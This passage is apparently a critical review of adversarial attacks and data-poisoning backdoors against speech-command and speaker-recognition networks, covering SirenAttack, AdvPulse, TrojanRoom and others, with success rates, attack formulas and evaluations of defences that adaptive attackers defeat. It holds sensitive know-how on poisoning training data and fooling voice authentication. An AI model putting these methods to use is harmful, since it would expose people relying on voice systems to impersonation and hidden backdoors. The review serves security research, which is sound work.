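They took 50 clips of each of the ten commands and tried to turn every clip into each of the other nine words. The attack succeeded in 87% of these 4,500 attempts and typically took 37 seconds. It always succeeded when any wrong label counted as success. In *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018), other researchers used the same attack to generate 1,800 clips. The classifier still gave 128 of them their original label. It mislabeled the other 93%, though not necessarily as the target word.

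Alzantot and colleagues also asked 23 people to label successful attack clips. Of their 1,500 answers, 89% were the original word, 0.6% were the target word and 9.4% were something else. Without results for clean clips, it is unclear how many of the mistakes the noise caused.

### How SirenAttack works

*Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) cautions that this attack may not work on newer recognisers. In *SirenAttack* (2019), Du, Ji and colleagues had already shown that a similar attack worked on several larger networks. They also attacked systems that classify speakers, music genres and sounds such as gunshots.

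SirenAttack has a white-box and a black-box version. Du and colleagues tested the white-box version only on DeepSpeech, a full speech-to-text system. They tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe ordinary sentences as commands such as "clear SMS history from my phone", and every attempt succeeded. This 100% success rate does not apply to command recognition or speaker recognition.

The black-box version uses particle swarm optimisation, a search modelled on a flock of birds. Each "bird" is a candidate noise. In every round, it moves towards the best noise it has found so far and towards the best noise found by the whole flock. For a target label t, the search tries to reduce

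gap = (largest probability of any other label) − (probability of t)

If the network assigns 0.7 to "yes" and 0.2 to the target label, "no", the gap is 0.5. Once the gap falls below zero, the network outputs "no". The same formula works for speaker recognition if the labels are people's names.

### Results for commands and speakers

Du and colleagues attacked the pretrained TensorFlow network and six larger designs that are better known for recognising images. They adapted the six to take spectrograms as input and trained each one separately for commands and for speakers. The command data came from Speech Commands and the speaker data from IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech by five men and five women.

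SirenAttack tried to make each model misclassify 2,000 command clips as each of the nine other commands, and 1,000 speaker clips as each of the nine other speakers. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the original recording with that of the added noise, so a higher value means quieter noise.

| Model | Accuracy, commands | Attack success, commands | SNR, commands | Accuracy, speakers | Attack success, speakers | SNR, speakers |
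|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow network | 96.1% | 95.3% | 22.4 dB | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| VGG19 | 91.4% | 88.1% | 18.2 dB | 85.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 dB |
| DenseNet | 94.9% | 86.9% | 15.3 dB | 84.3% | 94.7% | 15.3 dB |
| ResNet18 | 92.1% | 87.4% | 15.9 dB | 86.4% | 99.5% | 23.1 dB |
| ResNeXt | 94.3% | 90.1% | 17.0 dB | 87.7% | 95.6% | 20.9 dB |
| WideResNet18 | 90.8% | 89.3% | 17.6 dB | 92.4% | 94.0% | 17.1 dB |
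| DPN-92 | 95.2% | 83.6% | 14.0 dB | 86.9% | 92.8% | 15.5 dB |

All six designs were easier to attack when trained to recognize speakers than commands. On average, attacks succeeded 94.7% of the time for speakers and 87.5% for commands. The models' ordinary mistakes explain little of this difference. A model that mislabels a clean clip already gives one of the nine target labels, but this would add only about 1.4% to the success rate for speakers.

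The length of the recordings may explain more of the difference. IEMOCAP clips last about 4.5 seconds on average, while Speech Commands clips last one second. Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, explain that tiny changes to many samples can add up to a large change inside a network, so longer recordings may be easier to attack. Du and colleagues also trained the six designs on 11 longer commands, such as "turn off the light", spoken by speech synthesisers. The average success rate on these was 91.2%, about halfway between the other two averages, although the task was still command recognition. The results therefore don't show that recognising speakers is inherently less secure than recognising words.

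Du and colleagues describe the noise as less than 3% of the recording. At an SNR of 14 dB, however, their formula puts the noise at about 4% of the recording's power, which is about 20% of its amplitude. They cite a music-industry guideline that noise needs an SNR of at least 20 dB to be imperceptible, and only three of the 13 attack results in the table reach this. They argue that some audible noise is acceptable as long as people still hear the original word.

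Du and colleagues tested clean and attacked clips on 200 native English speakers, who identified the right word in 93.5% of the clean clips and 92% of the attacked ones. Nobody heard the target word. About half the participants found the attacked clips at least a little noisy, but few thought the noise came from the recording itself. All the attacked clips came from tests on the TensorFlow network, where the added noise was quieter than for any other command model. Du and colleagues did not test whether attacked speaker recordings still sounded like the original person.

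### What ten-way classification leaves out

Du and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified speaker recognition to a choice among ten people. They call this "reasonable and common" and cite Gong and Poellabauer, who had used four IEMOCAP speakers. Gong and Poellabauer said they used so few because the model would be more accurate before the attack, and an attack on an accurate model is more meaningful. Even so, their two networks identified the right speaker only 69% and 73% of the time.

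The simplification makes the two tasks easy to compare, since both use the same networks, the same search and ten labels. But it leaves out enrollment, the comparison of embeddings and the accept-or-reject threshold. All ten people are in the training data, and the network can only output one of their names.

IEMOCAP may also make the task easier than it looks. Gong and Poellabauer's four speakers came from two recording sessions, which suggests two per session. If the room or microphone differed between sessions, a network could use that difference to narrow the choice to two people.

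The missing threshold changes what an attack has to achieve. In *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a study of black-box attacks on speaker recognition, the attacker's goal is different for each of the three tasks. If S is a speaker's score, t is the target and θ is the threshold, the gap to close is

- closed-set identification: (highest other S) − S_t
- open-set identification: (the larger of θ and the highest other S) − S_t
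- verification: θ − S_t

An attack that succeeds in closed-set identification can therefore still fail in the other two tasks.

Chen and colleagues also tried a particle swarm on an open-set system that used i-vectors and a threshold of 1.45. The swarm succeeded in 33% of attempts, while their own method, FakeBob, succeeded in 99%. The swarm always failed when the recording's score for the target started at −0.5 or lower, and always succeeded when it started between 1 and 1.5. This shows that a swarm can fail when the target's score starts far below the threshold, but not how SirenAttack would have done, because the search differed in its details and the noise was much quieter, at about 32 dB.

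### An attack on speaker verification itself

Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, attacked a system that had the parts missing from SirenAttack's speaker models. The system uses cosine similarity to compare a new recording with the average of a person's enrollment embeddings. A final layer learns where to set the threshold and turns the similarity into a probability that the speaker is the same.

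The main tests are white-box. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each acoustic feature would make the system's answer worse, and then moves every feature by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

Here x is the list of features, and ε sets the size of the change. Kreuk and colleagues altered only the test recording, not the enrollment recordings. They trained separate models on two speech collections, YOHO and NTIMIT, with two kinds of features.

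| Training data and features | False acceptances before attack | False acceptances under attack |
|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel spectrum | 1.5% | 69.8% |
| YOHO, MFCCs | 4.9% | 94.6% |
| NTIMIT, mel spectrum | 11.0% | 79.2% |
| NTIMIT, MFCCs | 1.7% | 82.1% |

These figures are more useful to a bank because they show how many impostors the system accepts. But the models were weak even before the attack, with an overall accuracy of 82% to 88%. If half the test attempts were genuine, as the description of the data suggests, the models were already rejecting 20% to 34% of the genuine ones.

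Kreuk and colleagues also created attack recordings on one model and used them against another with different features. False acceptances rose from 16% to 46% when the models had the same training data and from 12% to 46% when their training data differed. The attacker didn't need the target's parameters, but both models had the same architecture, so these tests may overstate success against an unfamiliar system.

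Eight listeners then compared 50 pairs of original and attacked recordings and said which one in each pair matched a third. They were right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, Kreuk and colleagues had rebuilt both recordings in each pair from their features, so the test measured the effect of the perturbation but not any distortion from the rebuilding.

SirenAttack's 99.45% can't be compared directly with the 94.6% of Kreuk and colleagues. The first is the share of attempts in which an attacker who saw only the system's outputs made it name a chosen person from a list of ten. The second is the share of impostors accepted by a verifier when the attacker knew the verifier's parameters. SirenAttack's figure is good evidence that the search can control a classifier's label, but can't be used to estimate how often an impostor would get past a verifier.

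Some researchers seem to treat ten-way classification as a different problem from speaker recognition. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) credit Kreuk and colleagues with the first successful attack on speaker recognition, although Gong and Poellabauer had published theirs two months earlier. Lan, Zhang and colleagues compare nine attacks but include neither Gong and Poellabauer's study nor SirenAttack.

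### Transfer and defences

SirenAttack tested transfer to commercial speech-to-text services trained by others, using 500 command clips made to fool VGG19. Google's service returned the target word for 10% of the clips, Microsoft's for 14% and IBM's for 20.4%. The open-source recogniser Sphinx had the highest rate, 39.6%. The standard for success was somewhat loose, since the paper's examples include "yeah" for the target "yes" and "alright" for "right". SirenAttack did not run this test for speaker recognition.

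Du and colleagues also tried three defences. The first was adversarial training, which adds attacked clips with their correct labels to the training data. It reduced attack success from 95.3% to 17.9% for the TensorFlow command network and from 99.5% to 20.5% for the ResNet18 speaker model, while accuracy on clean recordings fell by less than two percentage points. The second defence, which replaces each sample with an average of its neighbours, reduced attack success to 20.6% for the command network and 28.5% for the speaker model. They warn that this could make the models less accurate on ordinary speech, but give no figures.

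The third defence was to lower the sampling rate, which reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% at one setting. A clip counted as defended whenever its label was no longer the attacker's target, even if the new label was also wrong.

An attacker who knows about such a filter can include it in the search. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen and colleagues first tested lower sampling rates on recordings they had made without the defence in mind. With a 10% reduction, the system accepted 17% of these recordings, down from 99%. They then halved the sampling rate and ran the attack against the defended system, and it succeeded every time. They suggest the lower sampling rate had made the recogniser worse.

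### Sound files only

Alzantot and colleagues and Du and colleagues fed their attack clips straight into the software. Du and colleagues argue that this is realistic for online services that check uploaded audio. For a phone or smart speaker, the attack would have to work over the air, which neither group tested. Lan and colleagues rank direct file input as the easiest way to deliver an attack, ahead of playing it through the air or over a telephone network.

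Timing is another problem, because SirenAttack fits its noise to one recording, sample by sample, and an attacker who plays noise over live speech cannot control exactly when the two will overlap. *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization* (Ishida and Ono, 2020) addressed this by testing every candidate noise at nine time offsets of up to half a second, so that the search favours noise that works even when it starts early or late.

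SirenAttack is also too slow for live speech. It needed an average of 101 seconds per clip for the TensorFlow network and six to ten minutes for the speaker models. To attack live speech, an attacker would need to prepare an effective sound in advance, without knowing exactly what the person will say or when.

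## AdvPulse: a short sound played over live speech

Li and colleagues designed AdvPulse for attacks on live speech. The attacker plays a prepared half-second sound from a loudspeaker while somebody else is talking to a device. The sound could come from a smart TV or the audio track of an online video. Li and colleagues made it sound like birdsong, which people might mistake for a phone notification.

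### One noise for each target speaker

Earlier the same year, a team with some of the same members had solved part of the problem in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2020). They attacked an x-vector system that had enrolled 109 English speakers and identified the right one in 92.8% of clean test recordings. For each speaker, they computed a single one-second noise meant to make the system identify everyone else's speech as that speaker's. The noise repeats until it covers the whole recording.

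The noise worked in 99.95% of attempts when it peaked at about 11% of the speech's peak level, and in 84% when it peaked at about 2%. Xie and colleagues then simulated how the louder version would sound in a five-by-five-metre room, and its success rate fell to 1.3%. When they recomputed the noise with simulated echoes from 100 positions in the room and tested it at 20 other positions, the success rate rose to 90.2%.

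They never played the noise in a real room. They also mixed it with the speech before adding the echo, so the two were always aligned and came from the same point. If a loudspeaker played the noise while a person talked, the two sounds would come from different points and would not always be aligned.

### The formal conditions

Li and colleagues start from a recording x of n samples and a much shorter sound δ of l samples. The recogniser f gives x its correct label y, and the attacker wants a different label, y*. They set three main conditions:

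- The attack is targeted if adding δ changes the label from y to the chosen y*. Any other wrong label counts as a failure.
- It is synchronization-free if this works for every delay τ between 0 and n − l, so that argmax f(x + shift(δ, τ)) = y*.
- It is universal if the same δ works with a probability close to 1 on new recordings drawn from a distribution μ.

The last two conditions are narrower than their names suggest, because a delay between 0 and n − l keeps the whole sound inside the clip. A half-second sound must therefore start in the first half second of a one-second command. An attacker who cannot see the speaker would have to play the sound repeatedly, as Li and colleagues propose.

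The distribution μ covers the speech of only one person, or recordings of only one word. Li and colleagues computed 90 sounds for each recogniser, one for each pair of true and target labels. The sound that turns "yes" into "no" was computed from recordings of "yes", and they do not report what it does to "stop". Someone attacking a command recogniser therefore still has to guess which word will be spoken. Someone attacking a speaker recogniser has to know who will talk, but not what they will say. The noises of Xie and colleagues depended less on the speaker, since each one worked on 108 different voices.

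To find each sound, Li and colleagues minimised the average of

L(f(x + h ∗ shift(δ, τ) + w), y*)

over training recordings x, random delays τ, room impulse responses h and background noises w. L is the loss, which is low when the recogniser gives the target label a high probability. Two more terms penalise loudness and any departure from the birdsong. Because the average covers many delays and rooms, a sound that works at only one instant or in one room scores badly.

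### Why half a second can change the whole label

Both recognisers examine short stretches of sound separately and then combine the results into a single decision. The x-vector network combines them by taking the mean and standard deviation of each output over time. Suppose an output stays at 2 throughout a recording, and the added sound raises it to 5 in a third of the frames. The mean rises from 2 to 3 and the standard deviation from 0 to about 1.4. The later layers receive only the mean and standard deviation, so the information that two thirds of the recording were untouched is lost.

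The command network's final layer is fully connected, so it adds up weighted contributions from every position in the clip. If the positions under the sound add enough to the score for "no", they outweigh the evidence for "yes" elsewhere, even if the sound doesn't drown out the word.

Li and colleagues checked this on the x-vector system with sounds about 0.16 seconds long. They placed one over speech and another in a pause between words, and both made the system name the speaker the researchers had chosen instead of the real one. The second result is more informative because there was no voice to mask during the pause.

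Speech-to-text systems are harder to attack this way because they produce a sequence of words. In a small trial on DeepSpeech, a sound played over the word "kitchen" changed "kitchen lights off" to "unlock the door". The effect usually faded after two or three words, and a longer sentence needed two separate sounds.

### The two recognisers

For speaker recognition, Li and colleagues used the public x-vector model with PLDA scoring. They enrolled the first ten speakers (three men and seven women) from VCTK, a collection of English speech. Each recording was 1.75 seconds long, and the system identified the right speaker in 97.2% of clean tests. For command recognition, they trained TensorFlow's small convolutional network on ten words, without the usual "unknown" and "silence" classes. The network was right 89.0% of the time.

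The white-box assumption is plausible for these two models because anyone can download the x-vector network and the TensorFlow code. But the attacker also needs the ten speakers' enrollment references, or something close to them, to calculate a probability for each speaker, and the references are not public.

### Results with sound files

Li and colleagues first mixed the sounds into test recordings digitally, moving each sound forward one millisecond at a time. The average attack success rate was 96.9% for speaker recognition and 96.8% for command recognition. The lowest rate for any pair of labels was 83.2% for speaker recognition and 86.1% for command recognition.

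These averages cover 1,125,000 speaker tests and 900,000 command tests, but most differ only in the delay. Dividing these totals by the number of delays and targets gives about 100 different speaker recordings and 200 command clips. The tests are therefore strong evidence that timing matters little, but weaker evidence of how the attack would perform on new speech.

In six of the 90 speaker pairs, the sound worked less than 90% of the time. Five of those six pairs combined a man's voice with a woman's, compared with 42 of all 90. A large difference in pitch may make the attack harder, but six pairs are too few to tell.

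In a separate test of sounds lasting 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, the success rate generally rose with length and exceeded 90% for sounds longer than 0.2 seconds. Li and colleagues chose 0.5 seconds to leave a margin for playing the sound through the air.

### Results in rooms and a car

For the over-the-air tests, Li and colleagues computed new sounds that accounted for echo, background noise and the limits of loudspeakers. To simulate the victim, a person held a loudspeaker that played recorded speech, while a second loudspeaker played the attack sound. In the office, the speech was played 2.6 or 3.0 metres from the microphone and the attack sound 2.7 or 2.6 metres from it. In an apartment bedroom, the distances were 1.6 metres for the speech and 2.7 metres for the attack sound.

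The attack sound was 50 to 55 decibels, and the speech was about 60. In the car, a 2013 Honda Civic, the built-in speakers played the attack sound and an iPhone recorded the result.

| Place | Speaker recognition | Command recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Office, first layout | 186 of 225 (82.7%) | 205 of 225 (91.1%) |
| Office, second layout | 208 of 225 (92.4%) | 207 of 225 (92.0%) |
| Bedroom | 209 of 225 (92.9%) | 195 of 225 (86.7%) |
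| Car, engine off | 48 of 50 (96%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Car, engine idling | 48 of 50 (96%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Car, driving at 30–40 mph | 37 of 50 (74%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |

Overall, 89.6% of the indoor attempts succeeded. In the car, 271 of 300 attempts succeeded, or 90.3%, across all three states of the car. The abstract of the AdvPulse paper gives 76.0% for vehicles, but that is the average for the moving car only, when the cabin noise averaged about 65 decibels and was louder than the attack sound.

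Each set of 225 trials consists of 15 speech recordings played 15 times each, and each set of 50 consists of five recordings played ten times each. If repeated plays of a recording tend to succeed or fail together, 225 trials provide little more evidence than 15 would. That may explain why speaker attacks in the same office succeeded 82.7% of the time in one layout and 92.4% in the other.

Li and colleagues also do not report how accurate the recognisers were in these places without the attack. In a noisy car, the recognisers would get some words wrong anyway, but those mistakes would only sometimes produce the target label, so they can't account for rates this high.

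### Live speakers, volume and distance

Four people then spoke commands into a phone while a laptop or a loudspeaker one metre away played the attack sound. The attack produced the target label in 237 of 240 attempts, or 98.7%. Without it, the phone had recognised over 95% of their commands. Li and colleagues did not try this with speaker recognition because they lacked the recordings to train on the participants' voices, so the evidence for attacks on live speech covers only commands.

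One of the four took part in two further tests, with 50 attempts at each setting. The attack worked every time when the sound was played at 55 decibels over speech of 60 to 62 decibels. It worked 94% of the time at 50 decibels and 64% at 45 decibels, which was barely above the room's background noise.

In the other test, Li and colleagues kept the volume fixed and moved the loudspeaker away from the phone. Every attempt succeeded at 1 and 1.5 metres, and 62% succeeded at 5 metres. At 5 metres, the sound reached the phone at 48 decibels, while the person was speaking at 74 to 78.

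AdvPulse calls the sound inconspicuous but reports no listening test, only a measure of how far the sound departed from the original birdsong. For the over-the-air versions, the signal-to-noise ratio was 4.7 decibels in the attack on speaker recognition and 6.0 in the attack on command recognition. If the "noise" in this ratio is the departure from the birdsong, it had about a third of the birdsong's power in the first case and a quarter in the second. People would certainly hear such a sound at these volumes, but whether they would find it suspicious is an open question.

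### Comparing the two tasks

The attack's success rates on the two tasks are close in almost every setting. Indoors, the overall rates are 89.3% for speakers and 89.9% for commands. Across all the room and car tests, they are 89.2% and 90.3%. These results support the modest conclusion that one method can control two quite different networks because both reduce a clip to one decision.

The attack's success rate was the same for both tasks, but this does not show that they are equally secure. The sound covers half of a command clip but only 29% of a speaker recording, which should make the speaker attack harder. However, the speaker attack was allowed to sound less like birdsong. In the file tests, its signal-to-noise ratio was 8.3 decibels, compared with 13.7 for commands, so it needed to depart further from the birdsong to reach the same rate.

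A sound for attacking command recognition also had to work on one word spoken by many people, while a sound for attacking speaker recognition had to work on one person saying many things. It isn't obvious which is harder, and Li and colleagues had about twice as many recordings per label for commands as for speakers.

### What a real system would add

Like SirenAttack's speaker models, the speaker recogniser in these tests has to name one of ten people and has no threshold. AdvPulse pushes the target's probability as high as it can, so the sound might also pass some thresholds, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

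All ten "victims" were also enrolled, and the training recordings included their voices. Needing recordings of the speaker is a smaller obstacle for a stranger who wants to pass as a customer, because they could record their own voice. They would also know what they were about to say, so they would need a universal sound mainly when the conversation is unpredictable, as in telephone banking.

An attacker's knowledge of the model matters more. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) computed universal noises on one speaker network and added them to recordings for several x-vector networks. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% or 100%, even with noises as large as 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. These noises had no particular target and did not imitate AdvPulse, but the result suggests that a universal sound may be useless against a model of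 a different design. Kreuk and colleagues did find transfer, but between models with the same architecture.

The tests also had no liveness check, which tries to tell whether a voice comes from a person or a loudspeaker. Li and colleagues argue that their attack could get around checks for a user's presence, since a real person is speaking. A detector that looks for traces of a loudspeaker might still find them in the added half second of sound.

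### Simple filters

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of processing that might destroy the attack sound before it reaches the recogniser. They used sound files with random delays. The table shows some of the settings.

| Processing | Speakers: accuracy on clean speech | Speakers: attack success | Commands: accuracy on clean speech | Commands: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
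| Removing frequencies above 4 kHz | 72.0% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Coarse rounding of samples | 18.2% | 77.5% | 74.0% | 96.8% |
| MP3 compression | 52.6% | 26.3% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| Sampling at 8 kHz | 11.7% | 10.5% | 88.0% | 97.9% |

None of the defences helped speech command recognition. Lowering the sampling rate had worked better against SirenAttack, probably because SirenAttack's noise depended on the exact value of each sample. AdvPulse's sound has to work at any delay, which favours broader patterns that survive such processing.

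In speaker recognition, MP3 compression and a lower sampling rate stopped most attacks but also greatly reduced the recogniser's accuracy. An accuracy of 11.7% is little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten speakers. Enrolling the ten people again from processed recordings might have preserved more accuracy, but Li and colleagues do not report trying this.

The attacks in the table do not account for the processing. Li and colleagues explain how an attacker could include each filter in the calculation, but they do not measure how well this works.

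### Defences when the attacker adapts

Two studies that appeared within two years of AdvPulse measured this for speaker recognition, but neither tested AdvPulse. Both used sound files and untargeted noise, which was mostly much fainter than a half-second chirp at 5 to 10 decibels below the speech.

Joshi and colleagues tested an x-vector network on 40 speakers. One of their defences was a vocoder, a network that reduces speech to log-mel features and then rebuilds the waveform, which they hoped would remove the attacker's noise. They also tried adversarial training and adding random noise before the vocoder. Each limit in the table is the largest change the attacker could make to any audio sample, on a scale from −1 to 1.

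| Defence | Accuracy, clean speech | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.01 | Accuracy under attack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.5% | 39.4% | 8.9% |
| Vocoder, attacker approximates its effect | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| Vocoder, attacker calculates its effect exactly | 97.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Random noise and vocoder, attacker calculates exactly | 95.8% | 86.7% | 14.4% |

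The two vocoder rows describe the same defence. It seems almost perfect when the attacker can only approximate the vocoder, but it is worthless at these limits if the attacker has the vocoder's parameters, so its protection depends on keeping them secret. Adding random noise first helps a great deal against faint attacks but not against loud ones.

Random defences also need careful testing, because an attacker can average over many random outcomes. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that white-box attackers who did this could get past added noise. Black-box attackers had more trouble, because they could not tell whether a change in the score came from their adjustment or from the random noise.

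Chen and colleagues compared 22 defences that process the sound or its features, and most became ineffective once the attacker took them into account. For example, one form of AAC audio compression kept a recogniser 76.4% accurate under the black-box attack FakeBob, but accuracy fell to 23.1% when FakeBob's search included the compression. Some compression methods with a constant bit rate resisted the white-box attacks. The researchers attribute this to a crude approximation in those attacks, which treated the compressor as if it returned its input unchanged, and they expect a better approximation to make the attacks more effective.

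Their best defence combines adversarial training with feature compression, which groups similar frames of a recording and replaces each group with its average. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result varies from run to run. They tested the defence on a network that identifies 251 speakers, against attacks that changed each audio sample by at most 0.002.

Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy on clean speech from 99.1% to 95.7%, while adversarial training combined with feature compression lowered it to 97.8%. Under a standard ten-step attack, accuracy was 0% without defences, 58.2% with adversarial training and 93.7% with the combination. Chen and colleagues then tuned the attack separately against each defence, using 1,000 of the recordings. Accuracy fell to 47.0% for adversarial training and 60.6% for the combination. The gain from adding feature compression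 shrank from 35 percentage points to less than 14, although the attacker now needed 27,500 queries per recording instead of 100.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack in the training data. Chen and colleagues tested Kenansville, which alters recordings by signal processing and distorts them far more than the attacks used in training. The adversarially trained network identified only 0.03% of those recordings correctly, no better than an undefended network. Adding feature compression raised this to 39.9%. Adding Kenansville's recordings to the training data did not help and made the network much less accurate on clean speech. A network trained against faint noise could remain vulnerable to a half-second chirp unless its training included similar sounds.

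## TrojanRoom: a backdoor triggered by a room's echo

An attacker who uses AdvPulse calculates a sound that exploits the recogniser without changing it. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the sound first and changes the model to respond to it. The trigger can therefore be something simple, such as a steady tone, that would not affect an ordinary model.

The network learns the rule during normal training. Suppose ten of 1,000 training clips contain a tone and are labeled "off", although the people in them say other words. Only the tone predicts the label of those ten clips, so the network can lower its loss by linking the tone to "off" while still relying on the words for the other 990.

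### Three measures of a backdoor

Researchers usually report three numbers: an untampered model's accuracy on ordinary recordings, how much lower a tampered model's accuracy is on the same recordings, and the attack success rate, which here is the share of recordings with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. Suppose an untampered model labels 930 of 1,000 ordinary clips correctly, for a clean accuracy of 93%. A tampered model labels 910 of them correctly, a loss of two percentage points. With the trigger added, the tampered model gives 950 of the 1,000 clips the attacker's label, "off", so the attack success rate is 95%.

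Someone who buys a trained model and sees 91% accuracy can rarely tell that it would have been 93% without tampering, because finding out requires an untampered copy trained in the same way.

### Ultrasound, tones and optimised sounds

Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, backdoored command recognisers with a 21 kHz tone, which is too high for people to hear. A recording sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain such a tone, so they first converted the Speech Commands clips to 44.1 kHz. The conversion adds no sound above 8 kHz, so only clips with the added tone had energy near 21 kHz. This probably made the trigger unusually easy to learn.

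The main tests used two convolutional networks and at most 80 altered training clips, which made up 0.59% of the ten-word training set or 0.21% of the 30-word set. The best triggers still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Longer tones worked better than short ones, and five short pieces spread over the clip often worked better than one continuous tone of the same total length. A third network, which uses attention to weight different moments of the clip, was harder to backdoor.

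Clean accuracy usually fell very little. The smaller convolutional network scored 90.13% on ten words without tampering and 90.14% with 80 altered clips. The larger one fell from 95.1% to 93.5% on 30 words, but its results varied a lot between training runs.

Koffas and colleagues calculated the attack success rate on the whole test set, including clips that already contain the target word. With ten equally common words, a model without a backdoor would score about 10% on this measure. This hardly affects a result of 99%, but it inflates lower ones.

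They also put a backdoored model on a phone and played the tone from home cinema speakers. In a silent room, the attack worked more than 80% of the time at up to one metre. When somebody spoke clearly, the tone was too quiet to override the word. The attacker could therefore make the phone report a command when nobody was speaking, but could seldom change a spoken command. A product that samples at 16 kHz would not pick up the tone.

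In speaker verification, customers enrol after training, so the attacker cannot pick one of them as the target label. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*. As Koffas and colleagues describe it, the attack divides the training recordings into clusters and gives each cluster a different audible tone as its trigger. The attacker hopes that one of these tones will make a recording resemble whoever has enrolled.

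Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked both tasks over the air in *Audio-domain Position-independent Backdoor Attack via Unnoticeable Triggers*. They optimised the trigger and the model together so that the trigger would work at any point in the speech and when played aloud in a room. Chen and colleagues, who later built TrojanRoom, object that this requires full knowledge of the network and complete control of its training; an attacker with that much control has little need to hide bad recordings in a dataset.

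Some of the same researchers continued this work in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024). They tested the attack on wake-word and speaker recognition, and report success rates above 98.2% with sound files and 81.0% in physical tests.

### Why playback spoils an added trigger

Suppose the attacker trains a model to respond to a sound δ, adds δ to some speech x and plays the result through a loudspeaker. In a room with impulse response h and background noise w, the microphone receives

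h ∗ (x + δ) + w = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ + w

The model learned to respond to δ, but it receives h ∗ δ. In the single-reflection room described earlier, a 200-millisecond noise burst becomes a 210-millisecond sound in which two copies of the burst overlap most of the time.

Chen and colleagues reproduced four earlier triggers and tested them over the air. A 1 kHz tone and a 21 kHz tone both became much less effective, the second because most recognisers don't process anything above 8 kHz. A burst of background noise still worked but made two of the six models clearly less accurate on ordinary speech. A trigger like the one Shi and colleagues used succeeded in 35% to 98% of attempts, depending on the model.

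Chen and colleagues instead used the distortion as the trigger, training the model to respond to h ∗ x. Any speech in the chosen room reaches the microphone in roughly this form.

A room's echo changes recorded speech in ways that do not depend on the words. One is how slowly sound fades. The reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, was 0.56 seconds in the smallest room of the main study and 1.97 seconds in the largest. At one frame every 10 milliseconds, the sound left after a word ends fades by about 1.1 decibels per frame in the smallest room and 0.3 in the largest. Log-mel features preserve this difference, so a network can learn it, although Chen and colleagues did not test which cues their models used.

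### What the attacker controls

The attacker, who could be a dataset publisher or someone who works for the developer, can alter training recordings but does not know the model's internals. The attacker can also enter the room where the finished system runs and speak to it like any other user. They know the room's approximate size, its wall materials and the device's position. The room must stay much the same between training and the attack.

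TrojanRoom makes weaker assumptions about the model than AdvPulse does, but it makes stronger assumptions about the rest of the setup, because the attacker must influence the training data for a system that will later be used in a room the attacker has already chosen.

### The pilot study

Chen and colleagues measured the impulse response of a 6.0 by 5.5 metre meeting room. They used it to add the room's echo to 10% of the training recordings for two models and gave those recordings a target label. The models were BC-ResNet, which recognised ten commands, and ECAPA-TDNN, which identified 100 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

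The researchers then played test recordings through a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from the microphone, where the room added its own echo. The backdoored models gave more than 98% of these recordings the target label. To test the models on ordinary speech, the researchers moved the loudspeaker to 0.2 metres, where there is little echo. Accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that of the untampered models.

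The pilot shows that a real room can activate the backdoor, but not that the models recognised this particular room. A model that had only learned to tell distant speech from close speech would have done just as well. Such a backdoor would be useless in practice, because any legitimate user speaking from across the room would trigger it.

### The main study

The full version of TrojanRoom changes the training to deal with this. Chen and colleagues altered recordings from a single class outside the list of valid answers, such as an unlisted word or an unenrolled person. They added echo from other rooms to the remaining recordings and kept their correct labels, so that echo in general did not predict the target.

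An attacker might be noticed measuring the target room's echo, so Chen and colleagues used a generative network to estimate it from a description of the room. On average, the estimated reverberation time was within a tenth of a second of the real value. The attack performed poorly when they used random impulse responses instead.

The researchers tested six systems in five rooms, ranging from 3.5 by 3.2 metres to 9.4 by 7.2 metres. They again used a loudspeaker in place of a person. The table shows the averages for the smaller version of each task.

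| System | Task | Accuracy, untampered model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 10 commands | 83.6% | 81.5% | 93.2% |
| Att-RNN | 10 commands | 91.5% | 88.9% | 94.5% |
| BC-ResNet | 10 commands | 93.0% | 90.5% | 92.9% |
| X-vector | 100 speakers | 93.0% | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| DeepSpeaker | 100 speakers | 97.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100 speakers | 91.9% | 90.9% | 100% |

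With 35 commands, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 98.5% of the time, and with 250 speakers it always succeeded. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in all 12 tests.

This loss raises BC-ResNet's error rate from 7.0% to 9.5%, about a third more mistakes, though Chen and colleagues call it negligible. A developer would still have trouble noticing it. The standard deviations of the command results ranged from about two to five points, so an accuracy of 90.5% would not look unusual.

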